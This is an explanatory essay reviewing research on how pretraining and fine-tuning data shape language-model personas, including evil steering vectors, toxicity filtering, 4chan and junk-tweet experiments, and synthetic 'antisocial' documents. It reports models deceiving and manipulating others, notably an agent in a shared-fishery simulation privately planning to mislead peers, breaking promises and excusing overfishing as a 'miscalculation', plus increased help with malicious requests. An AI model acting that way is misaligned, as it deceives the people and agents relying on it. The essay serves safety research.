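The vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may have existed earlier, but the method works only once a model can write coherent sentences. The evil vector reached full strength by about 12 billion tokens, almost as soon as it could be measured, whereas the humour vector had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. The researchers suggest this is because evil is simple and common online while humour takes more skill, but they don't establish which parts of the training data produce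 the vectors.

When a copy of the model trained on 21 billion tokens continued a sentence about how Alex would deal with business competitors, it wrote that he would produce things nobody else could. With the evil vector added, it wrote that "the only way to get rid of them is to kill them". Adding random vectors, or vectors the team built after shuffling the evil and kind labels, had almost no effect on the model's evil score. The change therefore comes from the evil vector specifically rather than from disturbing the model in general.

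An earlier study, *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025), found a much later onset. The researchers could not steer a model called CrystalCoder towards anger until about 68% of the way through its training, although it could express anger before that. They used a different model and a different way of finding the direction. They also applied a push of fixed size, whereas Moskvoretskii and colleagues adjusted theirs to the length of the activations, which varies a lot early in training. Any of these differences could explain the gap, so the figure of 0.22% shouldn't be assumed to hold for other models or methods.

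The early vectors also worked on the finished Olmo 3 chatbot, and those from later in pretraining had a stronger effect. This is surprising because the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions, which corresponds to an angle of more than 70 degrees. Post-training evidently left the directions usable but weakened their effect, mostly during preference training. Supervised fine-tuning had reduced only impoliteness, while evil and sycophancy fell once the model trained on pairs of better and worse answers. The final reinforcement learning made little further difference.

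The researchers repeated the work on Apertus, another open model, and found vectors for the traits in its earliest available copy, 1.4% of the way through training. Post-training suppressed most traits less in Apertus than in Olmo 3. Evil was the exception. Its vectors from before 13 trillion tokens, most of the way through pretraining, had almost no effect on the finished chatbot, so a direction found early can lose most of its influence.

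### Why a steerable direction is not a habit

Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and "post-training only tunes its volume", meaning how strongly the model expresses it. The seeding claim, however, depends on that strength. Their steering experiments measure the effects of increasing it.

The scores without steering better show what the model does by default. When the fully pretrained base model continued neutral prompts, such as one in which Alex advises someone on getting ahead at work, its text scored an average of 1.6 out of 100 for evil. Adding the vector raised the score by about 13 points. A working evil direction had been present for almost all of the model's training on trillions of tokens, yet the model seldom wrote anything malicious without steering.

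The low score doesn't show that the model avoids subtler tactics. The team defined evil as actively seeking to harm, manipulate or cause suffering out of malice, so a guilt trip from someone who means well might score close to zero. The definition also covers both manipulation and murder, and no vector in the study represents coercion alone.

A model trained on text that condemns evil would still form an evil direction. The vector is a difference between two averages, so the same line points towards malice one way and kindness the other, and a model needs some such distinction to predict either sort of character. In the earlier example of two imaginary collections of threads, most replies in one condemn a threat and most in the other applaud it. To predict either collection, a model must recognise a threat and anticipate how the person making it will continue, so it would probably form a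 similar direction from both. To find out which collection had led a model to make threats by default, researchers would have to compare what the two models write without any steering.

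## Experiments that add or remove hostile and trivial talk

Researchers can test how hostile text affects a model by changing how much of it is in the training data. They have filtered out toxic pages, mixed in posts from one of the internet's nastiest message boards, and trained finished chatbots on popular tweets. Nobody designed these experiments to test the seeding claim, so their relevance to it depends on what each team measured. A model's language can become more toxic, or its answers to a personality test darker, without any change in how it treats people.

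### Filtering out toxic text

For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models on altered versions of two public text collections, C4 and the Pile. C4 is a 2019 crawl of the web, and the Pile combines 22 sources, including web pages, books, code and chat logs. The models have 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, but the team changed only one feature of the data at a time.

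For the toxicity experiments they used Perspective, a tool that scores a text from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be profane, insulting, threatening or hateful towards a group. They removed every document that scored above a threshold and trained a new model on the rest. To measure toxic output, they gave each model the openings of various texts, drew 25 continuations of each, and used Perspective again to see whether any of them was toxic. To measure recognition, they fine-tuned each model on labelled examples and tested how well it told toxic texts from harmless ones. These are some of the results for C4:

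| Documents removed | Text kept | Harmless openings that led to a toxic continuation | Recognition on the hardest test (50 is guessing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 41.8% | 84.2 |
| Above 0.9 | 94.9% | 40.3% | 83.9 |
| Above 0.7 | 85.8% | 34.8% | 82.8 |
| Above 0.5 | 75.8% | 30.0% | 81.9 |
| Above 0.3 | 60.8% | 19.8% | 75.6 |

The strictest filter removed 39% of the text and reduced toxic output by 52% on the team's combined measure when the model was trained on C4. It also lowered the model's score by 8.6 points on the hardest toxicity recognition test, which people had written to fool classifiers, and by less than two points on two easier tests. Removing the least toxic 8% of C4 instead made the model slightly better at recognising toxicity and increased its toxic output by about 16%. On the Pile, the strictest filter reduced toxic output by 31% on the combined measure. The team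 trained each model only once, so small differences could be due to chance.

In an experiment more relevant to forums, the team trained models on the Pile with one kind of source removed at a time. Removing books reduced toxic output by about 6%, and removing web pages linked from popular Reddit posts reduced it by about 5%. Removing the "social" sources (chat logs, company emails, subtitles, parliamentary proceedings and the technology forum Hacker News) hardly changed it. These sources made up only 1.2% of the text and included no Reddit threads, so the result doesn't rule out forums as a source of hostile language. The experiment does show that a model can learn hostile language from other sources. Books contained the most profanity of any source, and they also scored high for quality. When the team filtered C4 to keep pages that resembled Wikipedia and books, toxic output rose by 7 to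 11%.

None of this tells us how often the models coerced or manipulated anyone. Consider two messages:

- "I'd hate your parents to hear about the gambling. Send me your password tonight and they won't."
- "You're a fucking idiot if you stay with him."

The first is blackmail, but it contains no rude words, so a toxicity classifier might well give it a low score. The second would probably get a high score, though it's only blunt advice. Longpre and colleagues used Perspective both to filter the training text and to score the output, so polite threats that Perspective missed could have stayed in the training data and gone uncounted in the results.

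When toxic text is removed from training data, the model's weaker ability to recognize it may matter more for coercion than the drop in toxic output. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) explains why removing toxicity differs from removing a subject such as medicine. A model that has read no medicine can fairly easily be trained to refuse medical questions, because it only has to notice that the material is unfamiliar. Toxic text is harder to detect this way, because the model has already seen nearly all the same words used harmlessly. This is probably even more true of coercion, which relies on common words such as "parents", "tonight" and "won't". If a developer removed every thread about blackmail, the model might have trouble answering a user who pastes in her boyfriend's message and asks whether it's normal.

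### Mixing in 4chan

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) did the reverse and added toxic text to the training data. They suspected that this would give the model a clearer concept of toxicity, which developers could then suppress more precisely.

The reasoning starts from the fact that a model has to represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. The team measured the overlap of a concept i as

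Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j,

where each v is a direction of length one. A value of 0 means that the concept has a direction to itself, and 1 means that it shares a line with another concept. If toxicity overlaps heavily with something harmless, then pushing the model away from toxicity will damage the harmless thing too.

The researchers first trained a tiny model with four dimensions to represent twelve patterns. The patterns' overlap would average at least 0.43 even if they were perfectly spaced, and in practice it was about 0.8. Patterns that were rare in the training data overlapped more than the others, but their overlap fell as the researchers added examples of them. C4 contains little toxic text, so in a model trained on it, toxicity might also overlap heavily with other patterns.

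They then trained versions of Olmo with 1 billion parameters on the same clean text from C4, about 20 billion tokens, and added enough posts from the anonymous message board 4chan to make up 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25% of the mix. Because the clean text stayed the same, no model could do worse merely from being trained on less of it. They trained each version twice, with different random starting points.

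To measure how well the models represented toxicity, the researchers trained simple classifiers on the activations of each attention head, one of the small components that move information between words. The classifiers' average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher for the model trained with 25% 4chan data than for the model trained with none. But the model trained with 4chan data also had more heads from which a classifier could identify toxicity very accurately. These heads matter for steering because the team changed the activations of only the 30 heads with the most accurate classifiers.

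The next table shows how toxic the models' text was when they continued passages about minority groups. Perspective again scored the text from 0 to 100.

| Correction | Clean text only | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |

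Before any correction, the model whose training data included 4chan was more toxic than the clean model. After every kind of correction, it was less toxic than the clean model, though the difference varied a lot and was under two points for supervised fine-tuning. Strong steering gave the lowest toxicity score but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Weak steering is the fairer comparison because it did almost no such damage, and the 4chan model still scored less than half as high as the clean model.

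Adding more 4chan data helped only up to a point. With steering, toxicity was lowest at 10% and then rose, though it stayed below the clean model's. With preference training, results were best at 10 to 15% and worse at 20%. Li and colleagues used small models and little data. They don't recommend 10% as a general rule, and they expect developers to find the right amount by experiment.

This counts against the simple version of the seeding claim, that more hostile text always produces a more hostile assistant. The more toxic of two base models can become the less toxic one after both receive the same correction. But the benefit came from corrections aimed at toxicity, or at least from training that favoured non-toxic answers. A model with a very clear concept of a guilt trip may keep using guilt trips if the developer's preference examples don't include any.

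4chan is also a poor stand-in for advice forums. Its users insult strangers and whole groups, usually with nothing to gain from the person they're addressing. Someone who wants his girlfriend's password has a reason to choose his words more carefully. The experiment measured toxic language, so it doesn't show whether training on text about him makes a model more likely to copy him.

### Popular tweets and dark traits

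In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested whether trivial social media posts harm models that have already finished training. They measured personality as well as reasoning and safety, which makes the experiment more relevant to how a model treats people.

They drew on a million posts from Twitter (now X) and defined junk in two ways. The first definition was based on engagement, with junk posts having fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes, and control posts having more than 100 tokens and no engagement. The second was based on quality. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, separated junk such as clickbait, conspiracy theories and boasts about perfect relationships from thoughtful or informative posts. Its labels matched human judges' 76% of the time. Neither definition depends on whether anyone in the post is quarrelling.

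The team took four finished chatbots, one from Meta's Llama family and three from Alibaba's Qwen family, and trained them to predict either junk or control tweets. Each set had 1.22 million tokens, and each model trained on its set three times. Dolma contains about 73,000 times as much Reddit text as either set has in tweets. The team then used supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 example answers so that the models could still follow instructions.

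A multiple-choice questionnaire then scored each model from 0 to 100 on eight traits. Three of them are known as the dark triad: psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, which is a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends. These are the scores under the engagement definition for the two traits that bear most on coercion and manipulation:

| Model | Psychopathy: before tweets | Control tweets | Junk tweets | Machiavellianism: before tweets | Control tweets | Junk tweets |
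|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 | 17.8 | 23.7 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 20.4 | 24.1 | 21.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 9.5 | 4.4 | 12.2 | 26.7 | 27.5 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 21.5 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 48.0 | 18.0 | 26.1 |

Llama's psychopathy score is alarming on its own, but unusual. Across the four models, junk produced scores averaging 11.5 points higher than the control posts did, and Llama accounts for nearly four-fifths of that difference. The control posts, long tweets that nobody had liked, raised Llama's score by more than half as much as junk did. In Qwen3, both kinds of tweets lowered the score a great deal.

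Results were mixed for Machiavellianism, the trait most relevant to the seeding claim. Compared with training on the control posts, training on junk posts raised scores by eight or nine points in two models and lowered them by about two points in the other two.

The team also varied the proportion of junk in Llama's training, and the psychopathy score did not rise steadily with it. The score was about 40 with no junk, 39 with 20% junk, 29 with 50%, 74 with 80% and 76 with 100%. When junk was defined by quality, the score fluctuated even more, falling to 9 at 80% junk and then rising to 46 at 100%. Reasoning declined much more smoothly, so the evidence that junk tweets damage reasoning is stronger than the evidence that they worsen personality.

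Hostility doesn't explain the pattern very well either. Under both definitions, the junk posts were on average more toxic, insulting and angry than the control posts, though none of the averages was high. The gap in toxicity was wider under the quality definition, but there Llama scored slightly lower on narcissism and Machiavellianism after training on junk posts than after training on control posts. Xing and colleagues treat anger and toxicity only as possible contributors.

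Further training on almost anything seems to undo some of the effects of post-training. One test measured how far Llama went along with harmful requests, with higher scores meaning more risk. Llama scored 61 before the experiment, 75 after training on ordinary web pages from C4, 83 after randomly chosen tweets and 89 after junk. Random tweets therefore produced most of the increase that junk did, and C4 produced about half. The researchers did not run the personality questionnaire on these extra controls, so it is unclear whether C4 also raises Llama's psychopathy score.

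They then tried to repair the model. When Llama criticised its own reasoning and tried again, it made even more mistakes. Criticism from GPT-4o-mini helped it stop skipping steps. More supervised fine-tuning, with up to 50,000 examples, helped more than extra training on clean text, but neither restored the model. After the best repair, it still scored 17 points below its original level on a reasoning test, and its score for harmful requests was 17 points worse. The team tested the repairs only on reasoning, long texts and safety, so we don't know whether they would have reduced the dark traits. Preventing the damage by making each training adjustment a tenth of the size worked better. The model kept most of its abilities, although it also learned less from the tweets.

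The experiment resembles further training a finished chatbot on a concentrated dose of one kind of text. In pretraining, by contrast, such posts are mixed with much more text of other kinds, and all post-training comes afterwards. Xing and colleagues also warn against extending their results to Reddit, where people write longer posts and reply to each other in threads.

### What a questionnaire can show

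Xing and colleagues defend their questionnaire by pointing out that it asks the model what it would do in concrete situations, whereas an ordinary personality test asks it to describe itself. This is an improvement, but the model still chooses from a list of answers. It has no goal of its own in the situation, and nobody responds to it by refusing, getting upset or giving in.

A model's test score can also change for reasons unrelated to malice. In *Experiences Build Characters*, Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) trained Llama 3 further on equal-sized samples of text from fields such as law, biomedicine and literature. The resulting models answered a test of the "Big Five" personality traits differently. The researchers linked higher extraversion to text with more commands. But commands are also common in instruction manuals, where they aren't a sign of an outgoing personality, so the test may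 partly measure writing style.

Training stage also matters. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), post-training lowered dark triad scores in every model compared with its base version. That study filtered out discussion of AI rather than hostile talk, so it does not measure the effect of training on forums. Still, it suggests that tweets may have undone part of Llama's training as a polite assistant, and that 5,000 example answers were not enough to restore it.

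To measure conduct, researchers have to put the model in a conversation where pressuring the other person would be useful and see whether it does so. *Story Imprinting* came closer to this by counting harmful advice to rude users, but it trained a finished chatbot on stories. None of the experiments above on toxic text or junk tweets included such a test.

### The missing forum experiment

No published study appears to have trained matched models on data with and without advice or drama forums and then compared how they treat people.

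The closest existing experiment is *DataDecide*, in which Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 public models on 25 mixes of data to learn how well small experiments predict which data will suit a larger model. The mixes include Dolma and Dolma without Reddit. The largest models have 1 billion parameters, and the team trained each of them on 100 billion tokens three times, from different random starts. They tested the models mainly on multiple-choice questions, along with some programming tasks. One of the multiple-choice tests, SocialIQA, covers everyday social situations, but it measures understanding rather than behaviour.

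Anyone could run a social test on those models now as an easy first step, but a difference between them would be hard to interpret because removing Reddit also removes its forums on history, cookery and programming. If the training data used Dolma's usual format of single comments, it also seldom showed a threat together with its replies. Base models this small can continue a story about a quarrel, but they can't sustain a long conversation.

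Researchers can already train models on forum text. In *RedditPersona*, Ghaffari, Goodarzi and colleagues (2026) gathered posts and comments from 112 Reddit communities about city life, then adapted a model with 3 billion parameters to the ten largest. The model learned to answer as a member of a named community, and the emotional tone of its replies came much closer to that of real ones. The researchers tested its fluency, its tone and whether a classifier could tell which community it was imitating, but not whether it had become more manipulative.

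A proper experiment could start from one large body of ordinary text and set aside 5% of the mix for threads. Everything else, including the order of the other documents, would stay the same. The models would differ only in what filled that 5%:

1. Threads from hobby and repair forums, where people talk to each other but seldom about their relationships.
2. Complete threads from advice and drama forums.
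3. Posts from those forums that describe coercion or manipulation, followed only by replies that condemn it.
4. The same posts, followed only by replies that approve.

Comparing the first two would show whether advice and drama forums have an effect beyond that of conversation in general. Comparing the last two would show whether it matters how the crowd responds, since both models would be trained on the same threats. If real forums don't supply enough approving replies, a model could write the replies for both versions, so that neither sounds more natural than the other.

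The researchers could first train models at the scale Soldaini and colleagues used to choose Dolma's contents, with 1.2 billion parameters and up to 150 billion tokens. Three runs of each version would make twelve models. Li and colleagues needed less than 12 hours on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train a model of similar size on up to 25.7 billion tokens. If training time grows in proportion to the amount of text, twelve models would take roughly 13,000 chip-hours. A well-funded laboratory could afford this, but a second round with models large enough to converse well would cost far more.

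All the models would then need identical post-training, with tests before and after it, because the 4chan experiment shows that the ranking can reverse after post-training. In one test, the model could try to arrange a shift swap with a colleague who keeps refusing, with no instruction about how hard to push. Raters who didn't know which model they were reading would count threats, lies, guilt trips and flattery separately. In another test, a user would describe the quarrel over her phone, and the raters would record whether the model advised her to use the gambling debts. The team should also run the toxicity classifier and the personality questionnaire on the same models. If those scores failed to predict which models made threats, researchers could stop treating them as substitutes for tests like these.

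Personal disputes make up far less than 5% of a normal training mix, so an effect found at 5% would need retesting at a realistic level. If the models behaved alike even at 5%, that would be strong evidence against the seeding claim, provided the test was sensitive enough.

Sensitivity could be a problem because threats are likely to be rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% level of significance, researchers need about

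n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

conversations with each model. If one model makes threats in 1% of conversations and the other in 2%, that comes to about 2,300. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.2%, it comes to about 23,500. Even then, the formula only establishes that these two particular models differ. Models trained on the same text from different random starts can also differ from each other, and with three runs of each version, a small effect of the forums could be lost in that variation however many conversations the researchers collect.

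## What a model learns about people and how it then treats them

Text about people can teach a model what to expect of them as well as how they talk. Someone who read thousands of posts about lying boyfriends might grow suspicious of boyfriends without becoming a liar. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) tested whether something similar happens to language models. They use "social prior" to mean a model's general expectation about its users' intentions. They changed this expectation by training models on invented reports about how people use AI, then measured what the models did. Unlike the experiments with 4chan posts and tweets, this one put models in situations where they might gain by deceiving others, though the reports it used were not forum quarrels.

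Words like "expect" and "believe" are shorthand here for patterns in a model's output. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether this shorthand is useful in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They inferred a degree of belief from a model's answers and used it to predict how the model would respond to new prompts. They concluded that the shorthand is useful, at least for highly capable models.

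### Four versions of the same documents

Kumar and colleagues began with public reports from OpenAI and Anthropic on how people use chatbots. From these they compiled 1,625 scenarios, each combining a field, a role and a task. They kept a scenario only if someone could plausibly do the task for any of four motives. In one, a brand strategist asks an AI to analyse how competitors position themselves:

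| Motive | What the strategist wants |
|---|---|
| Prosocial | To help a struggling artisans' cooperative get noticed and paid fairly |
| Self-advancing | To produce a better strategy and win a promotion |
| Task-instrumental | To finish the analysis and close the project |
| Antisocial | To find weaknesses in a competitor's clients and manipulate them into breaking their contracts |

Gemma 4, an open model from Google, wrote an outline for each document with the motive left blank, then wrote four versions of the document. The documents imitate 30 genres, including news articles, research papers and Reddit-style threads. Each of the four collections has 12,358 training documents, averaging just under 900 words.

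Every document also presents its motive as the most common one among AI users, either as a research finding or as common knowledge. In the antisocial version of the strategist's thread, a commenter objects that they only use AI to organise a calendar and write to a landlord. Another replies that this person may be an outlier, but the typical user "is playing a zero-sum game".

Gemma's instructions were to state people's motives without reproducing their messages. The antisocial collection therefore contains many descriptions of manipulation and coercion but few, if any, worked examples. If a model trained on it starts to deceive others, it must be relying largely on tactics it had already learned.

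For each collection, the researchers trained three copies of Qwen3-32B, a finished chatbot, to predict the collection's text. The copies had different random starts, and each processed about 43 million tokens, or roughly three passes through the collection. This is synthetic-document finetuning, further training on machine-written text that resembles pretraining data.

The antisocial models endorsed the antisocial account of AI users in 98% of test questions, compared with 7% for the original Qwen. Their answers about people the documents never described also changed. On a scale from 1 to 5, their agreement with statements such as "most people can be trusted" fell from 4.0 to 1.7, and they described the world in general as less good and less safe.

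### The trust game

In the trust game, a model starts with $10 and decides how much to send to another player. The amount triples on the way, and the other player may return some of it. If the model sends $4, the other player receives $12. If that player returns $5, the model ends up with $11 and the other player with $7. More generally, a model that sends s dollars and gets back a share r of the tripled amount finishes with

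10 − s + 3rs = 10 + s(3r − 1),

so sending money pays only if the other player returns more than a third of it.

Kumar and colleagues described the other player as a person, a regular user of AI assistants or an AI agent. In some versions they also showed the model a record of that player's past exchanges, which were either generous or exploitative. In others, a random device decided how much to return, though the other player still kept the rest. The device's record showed the same amounts as the person's. These are the average amounts the models sent after a record of ten exchanges:

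| Who decides the return | Record | Original Qwen | Prosocial | Antisocial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Generous | $6.2 | $8.6 | $7.3 |
| An AI user | Generous | $6.0 | $8.6 | $3.7 |
| A device | Generous | $5.1 | $8.9 | $9.0 |
| A person | Exploitative | $3.9 | $4.3 | $0.1 |
| A device | Exploitative | $3.6 | $5.4 | $7.2 |

After the exploitative record, the antisocial models sent a person eight cents on average but sent a device $7.19. The expected loss was the same in both cases, so the models were reacting to a person choosing to exploit them. They also treated AI users, the group in the documents, worse than other people with the same generous record. But when asked how much an AI user with that record would return if they sent the full $10, they said roughly $15, about the same as the prosocial models, so their stated expectations don't fully explain their choices.

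With no record to go on, the original Qwen model sent a stranger $1.54, while the antisocial models sent $3.47 and the prosocial models sent even more. Training on either collection made Qwen send strangers more money, so the antisocial models were distrustful only compared with the prosocial ones.

The prosocial models still sent a person more than $4 after ten exploitative exchanges. The original Qwen sent nearly as much, so the prosocial documents can't be the main cause. After only three exploitative exchanges, the prosocial models sent nothing. More evidence of exploitation shouldn't increase generosity, and the models may simply have processed the longer record badly. Kumar and colleagues rightly warn that greater generosity doesn't mean better judgement. A model that advises people about their relationships needs to recognise an exploiter as well as give a decent person the benefit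 of the doubt.

### How the models judged ordinary users

The researchers next used 300 tasks that each came in a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version. The antisocial models attributed bad intentions to 78% of the benign requests, while none of the other models did so for more than 2%. For ambiguous requests, the figure was 99% for the antisocial models and at most 23% for the others.

The antisocial models viewed ambiguous requests about the same way whatever the user had asked for before. The team sometimes placed five earlier requests from the same person before the ambiguous one. For example, a college instructor might first ask for a lesson outline with extra explanations for less prepared students, or for one that gave the instructor's own class an unfair edge over others. The other trained models suspected the second kind of user much more often than the first, while the antisocial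 models suspected both about equally.

Despite this suspicion, the models became much more helpful with malicious requests and somewhat less helpful with benign ones. On a scale where 0 means refusing and 1 means helping directly, they scored 0.27 for malicious requests, compared with 0.03 for the original model, and 0.79 for benign requests, compared with 0.87. One possible reason is that the documents present helping exploiters as a normal part of an AI assistant's job.

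The antisocial models were also the least sycophantic. On 300 requests for advice, they scored lower than any other model for validation, indirectness and accepting the user's framing, with scores between 2.5 and 3.6 out of 5. In one request, a woman asks whether she would be wrong not to help her husband negotiate a discount on a car repair, since she has already done so much for him this year. When asked to describe her, the original model wrote that she felt unappreciated and wanted balance. An antisocial model wrote that she was using the repair for retribution and "as a tool for emotional leverage".

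Models usually flatter people more when they assume people want validation. The antisocial models also assumed this, but the assumption no longer predicted how much they validated a user. So a more negative view of people can make a model less flattering, and a developer who tracked only sycophancy would have counted the antisocial training as an improvement.

### One bad agent in a shared fishery

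Kumar and colleagues also used GovSim, a simulation in which five AI agents fish in the same lake. The lake starts with 100 tons of fish, which is as many as it can hold. Each month the agents privately choose their catches, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double:

next month's stock = min(100, 2 × (stock − total catch)).

If each of the five agents takes 10 tons of fish, 50 tons remain and grow back to 100, so the fishing can go on indefinitely. Each agent's goal is to maximise its own long-term income. Five copies of the original Qwen sustained the fish stock for the full 12 months in all five runs.

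The team then replaced one of the five with an antisocial model. None of the 15 groups lasted the year, and they survived 3.7 months on average. With a prosocial replacement, 14 of 15 groups lasted the year. In the first month, the antisocial agent took 23.3 tons on average, while the others took 10 each. That leaves about 37 tons, which grow back to 73, and repeating the same catches would leave only 10.

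In every run, the antisocial agent wrote a private plan to mislead the others before its first catch. It later broke its public promises in 32 of 39 months. In one run the agent, called Luke, caught 25 tons and then reassured the others by proposing a limit of 15 tons each. They agreed, although the lake could not sustain that either. In its next private note, Luke called the agreement "a tool for manipulation, not a binding contract". It then took 24 tons. The lake was empty, and Luke told the group that the catch had been "a miscalculation".

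The model was instructed to give its reasoning before each catch, so these notes don't directly show its motives. But the plan, the catch and the excuse contradict each other whatever those motives were, so this was manipulation through deception. Luke's first note also mentions the threat of retaliation, but the agent never threatened anyone in the discussion, so the run isn't an example of coercion.

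The agent Luke caught 49 tons in two months through deception, but would have caught 120 tons by taking 10 tons a month for a year.

Groups of only antisocial models emptied the lake after 1.1 months on average. But groups of five prosocial models lasted the year in only 6 of 15 runs, worse than the original Qwen, so some of the damage came from the training itself, regardless of what the documents said about people. The training also made the models prone to answering in the form of articles, and the team had to give every model, including the original, a short round of reinforcement learning on an unrelated task before the fishery would run properly.

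### Controls and a second model

To test whether the effects depend on training a model only on hostile documents, the team mixed the antisocial documents into ordinary web text in different proportions. At 1% of the tokens, each model saw about 130 antisocial documents roughly three times. It then endorsed the antisocial account of users 64% of the time, compared with 13% after web text alone. Behaviour followed the proportion less closely. The models sent a stranger $4.38 at 1% and $3.51 at 100%. A small proportion of antisocial documents can therefore change what a model asserts about people, but nobody has shown that it can make a model lie to its fellow fishermen, because the team reported only beliefs and trust-game decisions for the intermediate proportions.

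The documents also described AI assistants as a source of leverage for exploiters, which might have taught the model how an assistant behaves. Kumar and colleagues therefore had the antisocial collection rewritten under rules that suppressed such descriptions, though a few remained. Models trained on the new version endorsed the antisocial account every time, and one such model per group was still enough to break all 15 fishing groups. In the trust game, however, these models sent AI users $7.25 after a generous record, about twice as much as the first antisocial models did. The special distrust of AI users therefore seems to depend on details of the documents, while the fishery result is more robust.

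Models trained on descriptions of misaligned AI, by contrast, endorsed the antisocial account of users only 8% of the time. When one of these models joined the fishery, 5 of 15 groups lasted the year. It usually overfished at the start, but it never wrote a plan to mislead anyone and nearly always described its own catch as cooperative.

To separate the effects of ill will from those of gloom, the team wrote stories about misfortunes that were nobody's fault, such as a late frost that kills every bud in an orchard. A model trained on these stories sent less money in the trust game, but it didn't suspect users or describe them as manipulative any more than the original model did, so gloom can't explain the suspicion of users. In the fishery, the model often answered with long stories about bad luck and gave no number, so that test has no usable control for gloom.

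The researchers repeated the main experiments on Olmo 3.1, a chatbot with 32 billion parameters. It adopted the beliefs in the documents, and its prosocial version again sent strangers more than its antisocial version did, $3.4 compared with $1.1. But the antisocial version expected slightly more money back than the prosocial one, so low expectations can't explain why it sent less. The antisocial version also sent more to an exploitative device than to an exploitative person, as in Qwen, but it didn't send the device more than the prosocial version did.

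Olmo's fishing groups often collapsed even without an antisocial member. Five copies of the original model lasted the year in three of five runs, and all 15 groups of prosocial models collapsed. Replacing one copy of the original with an antisocial model again made every group collapse, while replacing one with a prosocial model left only 7 of 15 groups intact.

### Does expecting bad faith produce bad conduct?

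Suspicion can make an agent behave badly even if it isn't malicious. In a lake that several agents fish, a ton of fish left one month becomes two tons the next, but only if the other agents leave it there too. An agent that is sure the others will take everything gains nothing from restraint, so it takes as much as it can. This gives the others a reason to do the same, which makes the agent's suspicion come true.

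People sometimes behave this way. In *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*, Petrova (2026) describes a study in which people played games with a partner whose decisions came from ChatGPT. Those who knew this expected the AI to be selfish, so they offered less money and refused to cooperate early on, and both sides did worse as a result. Wu and Shi (2026) note in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* that clinicians also report that aggressive children tend to see hostile intent where there is none.

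Luke's notes partly fit this account, since he assumes in them that the other fishermen are probably deceiving people too. But his behaviour didn't change even though the others had each taken a fair 10 tons and asked for balance. Self-defence might explain a large catch, but it doesn't explain the false excuse very well. Luke also calls exploitation the "central regularity" of the situation, a phrase from the description that the training documents were based on. The model may have applied the documents' account of AI users to everyone in the fishery, including itself.

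A bleaker possibility is that the training changed the model's own character. In a multiple-choice test, the antisocial models chose the Machiavellian answers 96% of the time, up from 22% for the original Qwen, and the psychopathic answers 96% of the time, up from 2%. A judge rated the alignment of their answers at 23 out of 100, down from 84. This resembles the emergent misalignment of chatbots trained to write insecure code.

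Kumar and colleagues tested this possibility by limiting how far the models' internal activity could drift from the usual Assistant persona, and by steering it along persona directions. Neither method much changed the models' beliefs or the amounts they sent. But the team didn't report fishery results under these conditions. They also had no control model that was equally malicious but didn't hold the antisocial beliefs about users. The model trained on misaligned-AI text isn't such a control, because its alignment rating stayed at 85. The fishery results therefore don't show whether the antisocial agent lied because it expected the worst of others or because it had become more malicious itself.

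The trust game gives better evidence that expectations matter. The antisocial models sent $7 to a device that returned little and gave the rest to somebody else, but they sent no more than a few cents to a person with the same record. A thoroughly selfish character would have no reason to send the device $7.

### From invented reports to real forums

The findings apply most directly to real text of the same kind, such as AI companies' reports on users who commit fraud. Posters on a relationship forum, by contrast, mostly describe someone else, such as a boyfriend, and rarely start a thread about one who behaved well. If a forum gives a model a hostile social prior, the prior may be more about absent partners than about the user. The model might tell the woman whose boyfriend read her messages that he is plotting to control her, when he may only be insecure. Kumar and colleagues didn't test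 for this fault, which is different from suspecting the woman herself.

Forum commenters also seldom say what most people are like. A commenter might write "he's playing you", which is a claim about one man. But a model may be able to learn a general belief from text that doesn't state it. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained ten chatbots on a few hundred short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. The reactions in each set all reflected one belief about oneself, such as being incapable, but hardly any named it. After training, the models chose answers expressing that belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often on other kinds of questions. Those trained on the "incapable" set also became more likely to answer "I don't know" to questions they could answer correctly.

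The same experiments suggest that a forum's influence would be weaker. When the reactions appeared as another person's thoughts instead of the model's own replies, the shift in one Llama model fell from 22 points to 16.5. Mixing in reactions based on a different belief weakened the effect more than mixing in neutral ones. Real forums contain other people's thoughts, which reflect many conflicting beliefs, whereas all 12,358 documents in the antisocial collection support the same conclusion.

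Timing matters here, as it did with the junk tweets. Kumar and colleagues trained finished chatbots. After that, only the short repair before the fishery could have weakened the effect, and it didn't target social behaviour. The experiment shows that a social prior can change a model's conduct, but not that a prior learned from forums in pretraining would survive post-training.

Available tests of current models suggest that ordinary training data has not left chatbots with a hostile view of people. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* reports that GPT-4.1's expectations in a trust game closely match people's.

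In that 2026 paper, the perceived warmth and competence of different kinds of players also predicted how much the model trusted them.

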